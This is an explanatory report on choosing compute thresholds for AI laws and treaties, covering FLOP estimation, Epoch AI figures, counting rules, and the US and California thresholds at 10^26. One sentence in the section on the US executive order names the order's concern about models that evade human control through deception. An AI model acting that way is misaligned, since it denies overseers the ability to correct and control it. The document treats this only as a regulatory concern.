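# Setting AI treaty compute limits by reference to existing frontier models

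## What does a compute line measure, and where can it sit relative to existing models?

Several laws and draft treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) cover models based on how much arithmetic went into training them. This amount, called training compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A compute line, or compute threshold, is a level of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act has a line at 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had one at 10^26. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of very capable AI, has drafted a treaty that would ban training above 10^24.

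Depending on the exponent chosen, a compute limit can exempt every existing model or forbid anyone to train most of the leading ones again. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, knew of no developer that had officially reported a model at 10^26 FLOP by July 2024, so a limit there would have exempted everything on the market. A ban at 10^24 FLOP at that time would have stopped anyone from training GPT-4, Gemini Ultra or their main rivals again. The effect of a given limit also changes over time. By April 2025, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cited estimates that put two publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP, and a ban at that level would have stopped anyone from training either one again.

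The frontier is the group of models with the most training compute at a given date. Many authors use the word for the most capable models, a group that overlaps with this one but may differ. A tier is the band between two lines, with its own duties or prohibitions. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The US line was one order of magnitude higher than the European one.

### Counting the operations

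FLOP measures the total number of operations in a computation, while FLOP/s measures how fast a chip performs them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s is then like the car's speed, and a slow chip can reach the same total as a fast one if it runs for long enough.

For most language models, two numbers are enough for a good estimate of training compute:

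C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which computes a prediction, takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change to reduce the error, takes about four. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) derive the formula this way in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. The European Commission (2025) gives the same approximation in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models.

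Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 as an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), makes a convenient example because Meta published both inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total. It is almost four times the EU's line, 38 times the line in MIRI's draft, and a little over a third of 10^26.

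Erben and colleagues compared this figure with a longer calculation that includes attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another and requires more computation as the text gets longer. The longer calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. The shortcut needs more care with other designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, where each token uses only some of the parameters and N must count only those.

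Drafters also have to decide which operations to count, and the sources disagree about this. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long main run in which a model learns from a large body of data. Their reasons are partly practical, since companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, often for different customers, and each version would need a new count. They add that the measured relation between compute and performance holds for pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent.

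The European Commission counts more of the compute. To decide whether a model has crossed the 10^25 line, a provider must include fine-tuning and the generation of any synthetic training data that it keeps private, including discarded samples. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. The Commission leaves out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one.

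Heim and Koessler's point that fine-tuning takes a small share of compute is now out of date. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, the training that follows the main run. With that split, a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training has a total of about 1.1 × 10^25, so whether it crosses a line at 10^25 depends on whether the definition counts post-training. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have passed the line. These details matter a good deal to a developer who plans a run to stop just short of a line, but hardly at all for a model ten times above or below it.

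### What it takes to reach a line

The Commission's guidelines give a second way to estimate training compute, based on the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieve (the utilisation). Rearranging the formula gives the number of chips a developer needs, and for how long, to reach a given line.

The table does this for the H100, a widely used AI chip from NVIDIA. It assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40 percent. The two rents are $2 and $7 per chip-hour. Most on-demand offers fell within that range in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, Narahari's survey for the computing marketplace Akash. A chip-day is one chip running for one day.

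| Training compute | H100 chip-days | Time on 10,000 H100s | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $7 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 293 | 42 minutes | $14,000 | $49,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,300 | 2.9 days | $1.4 million | $4.9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 293,000 | 29 days | $14 million | $49 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.93 million | 293 days | $140 million | $490 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 29.3 million | 8 years | $1.4 billion | $4.9 billion |

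Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, or about 1.3 million chip-days, which implies that its chips achieved roughly 35 percent of their peak performance. The table's assumptions would give 1.1 million chip-days, so they are slightly optimistic about chip efficiency.

Published cost estimates for the same line differ widely, mostly because they are based on different speeds and prices. Heim and Koessler put 10^25 FLOP at $7 million and 10^26 at $70 million, with a rent of $1.80 an hour. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's 2024 note, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, gives almost the same figures at $2 an hour. Both estimates are about half of what the table shows at $2 because they are based on a higher speed. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with less precise 8-bit numbers. Clark assumed 8-bit training,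 and Heim and Koessler's totals imply a similar speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer who can train in 8-bit reaches a line in about half the time and at about half the cost.

Clark then multiplied the result by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures, which brings the cost of reaching 10^26 to $104 million. On the older A100 chip, the cost was $119 million before any such allowance. Rental prices also vary. Narahari's highest offers reach about $12 an hour, while IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in an October 2026 update, lists reserved capacity at Amazon for $5.97. Rents can also rise as a chip gets older. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that H100 rents had gone up by 40 percent. These costs cover only one final run. Heim and Koessler's figures leave out salaries and all the computing that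 a developer does outside pre-training, so a company that can reach 10^26 has a budget a good deal larger than the cost of reaching it once.

### Above, at or below the frontier

Regulators use compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the planned number of parameters and training tokens, whereas developers can test for dangerous capabilities only once they have a model. Compute is a crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, which tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but Heim and Koessler stress that each of these links is loose.

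Drafters therefore can't tell from a figure like 10^25 FLOP alone how dangerous a model trained with that much compute is, and they have mostly looked instead at models they already know. The model or group of models used as the reference is called the line's anchor. Heim and Koessler distinguish three places where a line can sit relative to its anchor, with figures that describe mid-2024.

A line above the frontier, at that time somewhere from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, covers only models that nobody has built yet. Heim and Koessler consider these the most important models to cover, since they may have dangerous capabilities that no one has seen or can predict well. Such a line lets regulators concentrate on the few models most likely to be risky. But it may miss other risky models, including any already in use.

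A line at the frontier, which was 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in 2024, also covers the leading existing models. Heim and Koessler support this position because those models show early warning signs of some dangerous capabilities. Some developers had also reported that their models were not dangerous, and governments may want to check such reports and make sure that every company at this level runs the tests. Heim and Koessler name no drawback specific to this position, but their description implies that the rule would burden developers whose models pose little danger if those reports are right.

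A line below the frontier, which in 2024 meant 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, leaves a wide margin of safety in case smaller models turn out to be more capable than expected. It is also the most likely to catch harmless models, which costs their developers money and takes up regulators' time checking the developers' reports. The number of models covered grows quickly as the line drops. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* counted more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, up from two in 2017, and judged a line below the frontier unwarranted for now because smaller general-purpose models had not posed extreme risks. Heim and Koessler call a low line very cautious, but think it could be right in future if society adapts too slowly to more capable models.

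According to Heim and Koessler, each of these choices implies a judgement about the anchor. In 2024, a regulator who chose 10^26 should have believed that no existing model had worrying capabilities, even with the best available post-training. One who chose 10^25 should have concluded that models like GPT-4, and products like ChatGPT that developers build on them, needed oversight. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be equivalent to as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Developers can apply these improvements years after a model's main training run. To allow for this, they suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude, which means setting a lower line.

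### A line at the danger point

A drafter could also aim to set the line without reference to existing models, at the training compute where a model would first have a specified dangerous capability, such as giving a terrorist real help with a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes most of the steps. Regulators first set a limit on risk, stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. Analysts then map how a model could contribute to that harm and identify the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Someone would still have to estimate how much training compute produces that capability.

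Such a line is appealing because the reason for it would not depend on what companies have built. But every step in setting it needs an estimate, and the estimates are poor. Koessler and colleagues call risk estimates for AI still highly unreliable, and would use compute only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, expect that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range of plausible values and no clear line. They recommend a margin of safety to compensate. A range three orders of magnitude wide could run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP and cover all of Heim and Koessler's positions, in which case the drafter would have to choose among them on other grounds.

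### Distance from the frontier

"Above" and "below" do not tell anyone how far. A ratio does:

distance from the frontier = line ÷ training compute of the largest known model at the same date

A distance greater than 1 means the line exempts every known model. A distance of 0.1 means the line is one order of magnitude below the largest model. Kumar and Manning take Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as the largest model of 2023. Relative to that model, the US line had a distance of 2 and the EU line 0.2, while a line at 10^24 FLOP would have had a distance of 0.02.

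The ratio needs a date because the largest model keeps changing. A fixed line stays at the same number until someone amends it, so its ratio to the largest model falls whenever a developer trains a larger one. A moving line keeps the same ratio because a rule ties it to the largest model. Kumar and Manning forecast that a moving line at a ratio of 0.1 would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Erben and colleagues advise regulators to use compute lines to pick out a similar number, the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

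### What a line triggers

Where to set a compute line and what happens above it are separate decisions. The US executive order required companies to notify the government of training above its line and to share the results of their safety tests. The EU sets a lower line with heavier duties. Providers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. MIRI's draft sets a still lower line and prohibits training above it.

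A single rule can also set different requirements at different compute levels. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes a 2024 US proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, under which developers of smaller models would register them and run benchmark tests, while developers of larger models would need an approved safety plan and a permit. Other proposals add an upper limit above which nobody could train a model, with narrow exceptions, such as one for a multinational safety consortium.

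How much harm a misplaced line does depends on what the line triggers. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. Under a reporting rule at that level, the developer of a harmless model would have lost some staff time. Under a training ban at the same level, no one could have trained an equivalent of any of the 30 from scratch, harmless or not. Mistakes are also easier to correct under a reporting rule. The EU lets a provider show that a model above the line poses no systemic risk. A training ban would prevent the developer from building the model and running the tests that could show this.

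For reasons like these, Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, the stricter the requirements, the higher the line should be. Because compute is only loosely related to risk, they want it to trigger mainly notification and closer examination, with the results of that examination deciding which safeguards a model needs. They allow an exception where a line is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies.

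By that principle, the existing lines are in the wrong order, because the highest line carries the mildest of the three consequences and the lowest carries the harshest. But the principle assumes that the line is a first filter, followed by better tests, and that catching a harmless model is an error worth avoiding. Someone who expects no test to recognise a dangerous model in time, and who thinks missing one could be irreversible, will accept a line that catches many more harmless models.

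## How much compute did existing models use, and how reliably is it known?

Treaty drafters who base a compute limit on existing models need to know how much compute those models used, but for most leading models only the developer knows. Meta published its figure for Llama 3.1 405B, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally don't publish theirs. The figures quoted for GPT-4 or Gemini are often estimates from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of models.

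The table lists eight models in increasing order of training compute. The first two figures are derived from details that DeepSeek and OpenAI published, and the last six are Epoch's.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | good for the main run, rough for post-training | published parameters and tokens |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10^24 | within about a factor of two | published chip-hours |
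| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | low precision | leaked hardware and duration |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | high precision | published parameters and tokens |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | low precision | benchmark scores and some hardware details |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | speculative | comparison with other models |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | high precision | hardware, duration and company statements |
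| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | approximate | Epoch AI's largest known run |

All eight models are above 10^24 FLOP, six are above 10^25 and three are above 10^26. Claude Opus 4 could easily belong on the other side of 10^26, since Epoch's estimate ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch reasoned that Opus 4 is larger than Anthropic's earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably took 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and that it may be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Epoch's estimates for those two models differ by a factor of seven.

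### Three ways to estimate training compute

When a developer doesn't report a total, Epoch has three ways to estimate it, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out with worked examples.

Epoch prefers to count the operations from the number of parameters and the amount of data, using the formula C ≈ 6ND. The data term has to include repeats, so a model that reads the same 5 trillion tokens three times has processed 15 trillion. DeepSeek-R1 is a convenient case. DeepSeek built it on a base model, DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

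6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If post-training made up about 20 percent of the total, as in the estimate Erben and colleagues cite, the total is 4.1 × 10^24.

The second method starts from the hardware, like the one in the Commission's guidelines. For GPT-4, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by SemiAnalysis, which point to about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. With 95 days and a utilisation of 33 percent, the calculation is:

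25,000 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical utilisation for large training runs. If the leak is right, that range and a training time of 90 to 100 days put GPT-4's training compute between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's 10^25 threshold and well below 10^26. Most of the uncertainty is about the leak. Epoch's guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate because the inputs are second-hand, although Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives it the milder label shown in the table.

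Numerical precision can affect a compute estimate as much as utilisation does. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. At 40 percent utilisation, that is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips used 16-bit numbers and 6.0 × 10^24 if they used 8-bit numbers. The table's figure lies between the two.

The third method estimates compute from test results, and Epoch uses it when it knows neither the model's size nor the hardware. For each of several standard tests, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the score of the model in question, and takes the median of these estimates. Developers keep getting more capability out of the same compute, so Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3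 family. It doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute while answering.

Epoch inferred these figures from benchmark performance, so it warns against using them to study how compute relates to benchmark performance. The warning also applies to treaty drafters. Citing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, as evidence that 3 × 10^25 FLOP produces a certain level of capability is circular, because Epoch estimated the model's compute from its capability.

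### How an error moves a model across a line

Epoch tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew. It left out one model or family of models, fitted the curves to the rest, and compared the resulting estimate with the true figure.

| Left out | True compute | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
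| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The seven estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Two of them put a model on the wrong side of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. The clearer case is Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose true compute is about a fifth below the threshold but was estimated to be 50 percent above it. The other is the middle-sized Llama 3 model. The sample is small, and all the models in it are from 2024.

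These errors affect people without access to the developer's records, including the officials who set the compute threshold and any foreign government that wants to check compliance. They don't decide whether a law applies to a particular developer, because the developer can work out the true figure.

Some models are so close to a compute threshold that a judgement call decides which side they fall on. Inflection, an American start-up, said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under 10^25. Epoch listed the model at 1.0 × 10^25 anyway, because it outperforms Inflection-2, for which the company had reported that amount. The model's place on Epoch's list therefore depends on a leak about GPT-4's hardware and on an assumption that a better model took at least as much compute as a worse one.

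Around the middle of 2025, Epoch counted 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP. It had high-precision compute estimates for nine of them and low-precision estimates for 14. The other ten were speculative, and for eight of those, including o1, Epoch gave no number and only judged the model likely to be above the threshold. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch could not rule out that they were above it. Including all 22 would have raised the count by two-thirds, to 55. Counts at lower thresholds have also been uncertain. Epoch's *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might have been above it but had no confirmed training details.

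The thresholds in the treaty drafts and laws are mostly a factor of ten apart, so a typical error of a factor of 2.2 can put a model in the wrong tier unless its compute is near the middle. In the tier between 10^25 and 10^26, an error of that size in either direction leaves a model in the right tier only if its compute is between 2.2 and 4.5 × 10^25, roughly the middle third of the tier on a logarithmic scale. An error of a factor of 5.0, the top of Epoch's interval, can put any model in that tier on the wrong side of a threshold, because even a model in the exact middle, at about 3.2 × 10^25, is only a factor of 3.2 from either one.

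Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes its "confident" records as accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. A margin of a factor of 10 in both directions is wider than any single compute tier. Epoch's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, covers nearly a whole tier. Epoch inferred that range from comments by Anthropic suggesting that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

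Compute estimates based on published details, such as those Meta released for Llama 3.1 405B, are much more reliable than other estimates. The poor estimates are mostly for closed models from the leading companies, the models treaty drafters would most like to use as reference points.

### Models from 2026

By early December 2026 no developer had publicly reported a training run above 10^27 FLOP, though the highest published figures are close to that level. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP, more than fifty million times the compute of the first GPT in 2018. That implies at least 9 × 10^26 FLOP, almost twice Epoch's figure for Grok 4.

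Claims about other models are weaker. Transformer reported in 2025 that some people believed xAI, the developer of Grok, had already reached 10^27 FLOP, but called this dubious because other estimates were nearer 10^26. Josh You of Epoch did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. It quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation, based on Anthropic's total computing power, that Mythos Preview took around 10^27 FLOP.

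On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier of capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. He conceded that publishing this information puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, which is why laboratories usually keep such figures secret, but he thought the matter important enough to justify it.

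The statement gives an upper bound for most models but doesn't specify which ones. Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed public estimates of training runs, pointed this out in a reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable and probably Opus 5.5, may still have exceeded 10^26, and uses 3 × 10^26 as a guess for Fable 5. Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview is about three times higher. Yet Anthropic's charts, reproduced in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), show the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for both models.

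Nesov had also guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series. After the disclosure, Nesov worked through a version with a quarter of that compute, about 7.5 × 10^25, and now leans towards it. A correction that large can put a limit above the models it was meant to cover. For example, a drafter who believed that models like Opus 4 took 3 × 10^26 might have set a limit of 10^26 to cover them, a third of their supposed compute. If the lower figure is right, that limit is 1.3 times their actual compute and exempts all of them.

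There is some reason to expect the estimates to be too high. Five of the seven estimates in Epoch's test were, and a method that infers compute from capability will overestimate the compute of any model whose developer has found a more efficient way to train. Epoch declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores for this reason.

### Which operations count

Two people with full access to a company's records could still report different totals for the same model, because definitions of training compute differ. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. California's SB 53, a 2025 law with a threshold of 10^26 operations, also counts any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. (In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.) The European Commission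 also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

A hypothetical but realistic example illustrates the differences. A developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and then uses another 4 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some of the training text came from the developer's own larger parent model, which has 2 trillion parameters and generated 5 trillion tokens. Generating text needs only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training the parent on 25 trillion tokens had already taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

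| What the total includes | Whose rule | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | Heim and Koessler | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Plus fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | SB 53 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Plus private synthetic data | European Commission | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Plus training the parent model | none of the three | 4.3 × 10^26 |

With a threshold of 10^26, the model is exempt under the first rule and covered under the others. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so a literal reading excludes it, though a regulator might argue that it counts as part of the original training run.

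Transformer reported in 2025 that effective post-training was starting to cost about as much as pre-training. If a developer spends equally on both, its compute total is twice as high under SB 53 as under Heim and Koessler's rule.

Post-training also accounts for a growing part of what models can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, according to 机器之心's report. The two models have almost the same pre-training loss, which suggests that their main runs were similar, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. Counting only pre-training compute could therefore give nearly the same figure for both. Kaplan also expects that a limit on pre-training loss would push laboratories towards smaller base models with very heavy reinforcement learning.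 A compute limit that ignored reinforcement learning would give them the same incentive.

Heim and Koessler object that every fine-tuned version would need its compute counted again. That seems manageable for the few companies near 10^26, but it would be a lot of work for the much larger number of developers near 10^24.

It is harder to decide how to count distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model. The smaller model gains some of the parent's abilities, but its total doesn't include the parent's compute. In the invented example, including it would more than triple the figure. However, if one parent helps to train ten small models, its compute would count ten times, and all ten might exceed the limit however weak they were. The parent may also belong to another company that keeps its compute secret, in which case the smaller model's developer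 couldn't calculate the total.

The training compute figures in Epoch's public database include pre-training and any pre-trained models the developer used as components, but Epoch records fine-tuning in a separate column. If drafters base a limit on these figures and then count post-training toward it, the limit will apply to somewhat smaller models than they intended. Epoch also does not adjust its figures for numerical precision.

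Even Anthropic's disclosure is ambiguous about synthetic data. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the 10^26 figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, but did not mention synthetic data. A Claude model just under 10^26 by Anthropic's count might therefore be over it by the Commission's.

### What developers would have to declare

Governments that negotiate a treaty around existing models may know little more than the public does about how much compute those models used. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. To settle the question, it will use direct statements by developers first and Epoch's estimates second, then turn to experts and other research organisations if neither is available. A treaty body with no right to demand data would have to work the same way, and a training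 ban might depend on the result.

Public estimates also leave out unannounced models. Rahman and colleagues warned in 2024 that laboratories may keep large models secret and that outsiders do not know how many exist. Anthropic's charts now include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, the last of which is the strongest model the company uses internally. A limit set relative to the largest public model may therefore be further below the real frontier than it appears.

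Companies would also have reasons to misreport their compute. A developer just above a fixed limit gains by reporting less. If the limit instead rises with the compute of the largest model, that model's developer could gain by reporting more, because a higher figure raises the limit for everyone.

A bare total would not help much, since nobody could check it or convert it from one counting rule to another. A useful declaration would need at least:

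- the number of parameters active for each token, the number of training tokens, and how many times the model went through them
- the type and number of chips, the hours they ran, and the numerical precision
- separate totals for pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, including discarded samples
- any parent model, with its developer and its training compute if known
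- every model above the treaty's lowest line, whether or not the developer has released it, with the dates of training
- the method of calculation and its margin of error

With the first two items, an inspector can calculate the total in two independent ways and compare the results. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two totals agree if the chips ran at about 35 percent utilisation, which is within Epoch's typical range. If Meta had declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP to stay under the EU's threshold, the same chip-hours would have implied 7 percent utilisation, and an inspector would have asked why. The check fails if the developer also understates the chip-hours, so someone would have to verify those too, perhaps from the data centre's records.

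Much of this information is commercially sensitive, because competitors can learn a good deal about how a company trains its models from parameter and token counts. A treaty body could receive the details in confidence and publish only each model's tier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes one way to check private figures. The company plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams', and have them monitor measurements such as how it divides its compute. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators. Both companies are American, and their plans are voluntary. A breakdown of compute by activity doesn't give the total for each model, but evaluators with that kind of access could probably check the totals too.

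Better data would considerably narrow the range of estimates that leave it unclear whether a model has passed a threshold. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, an error of a factor of 2.2 makes that range 4.5 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25. With the 30 percent error that the Commission accepts from providers, the range is 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25.

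## Why did US rules choose 10^26 FLOP, just above the models of 2023?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required AI companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, the best-known large model at the time, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold was almost five times higher. In an April 2024 article that preceded his paper with Koessler, Lennart Heim still knew of no public model that had reached the threshold.

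President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have put its 10^26 FLOP threshold into law, and at least four federal bills or drafts have used it. Developers have meanwhile trained models with up to about nine times that much compute, so the threshold is now well below the frontier.

### What the order said and what analysts infer

The text of the order in the Federal Register (2023) gives no reason for the number. As quoted in *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, the order was concerned with models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The Secretary of Commerce had to translate this concern into technical conditions and keep them up to date, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence services. The 10^26 threshold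 applied only until the Secretary set those conditions, as did a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Companies above the line, or planning to cross it, had to report:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they secured them
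- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model

Until the government published guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. Section 4.2, which contains the 10^26 FLOP threshold, required companies to share information but not to get approval before training or releasing a model.

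The same section also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report it. Such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds (11.6 days) at full speed, or in 29 days at 40 percent utilisation. It would need about 101,000 H100 chips and would have roughly 13 times the peak speed of the cluster that reportedly trained GPT-4. The government would therefore have learned of any single data centre that could reach the 10^26 threshold for models within about a month, which in 2023 meant machines much larger than those used to train existing models. The order doesn't explain the connection between the two thresholds, but the connection is consistent with the drafters aiming at the next generation of models.

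Heim goes further, reading the order as using 10^26 because its drafters judged that no current model had capabilities of significant concern. Heim infers this from where the threshold sits, since the order contains no such judgement. Drafters of such rules have described a more modest aim. According to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 Associated Press story, they acknowledged that the number was an imperfect starting point for separating the best systems of the day from a more powerful next generation.

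The exact figure may simply be a convenient round number. The first power of ten above GPT-4's estimated compute is 10^26, and the next, 10^27, would have been 48 times that estimate. Neither the order nor Heim offers evidence that dangerous capabilities begin at 10^26 rather than at, say, 6 × 10^25. It seems best to read the threshold as meaning "larger than anything we have seen".

Kumar and Manning estimate that two public models had exceeded 10^26 FLOP by April 2025, three months after the order was revoked. Their developers had presumably started training them while the order was in force, so the duty to report planned runs may have applied. Otherwise, the threshold had little time to have any effect.

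### California tries the number twice

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, used the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP but covered a model only if it had also cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

Beyond reporting, SB 1047 would have required developers to assess the risks of a covered model before using or releasing it, and barred them from using it if there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous economic damage. A California Assembly analysis stressed that the bill did not create a licensing system or ban models above a compute threshold. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have produced a new covered model, while a lighter modification would have counted only as a derivative of the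 original.

The cost test, which seems to protect small companies, could also have raised the effective threshold above 10^26 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would have been exempt. If the price then halved, the effective threshold would have risen to 2.9 × 10^26. At the higher prices in the first section's table, which start at $140 million for 10^26 FLOP, the cost test would have made no difference. Two developers with identical models could therefore have had different duties if one trained on cheaper chips.

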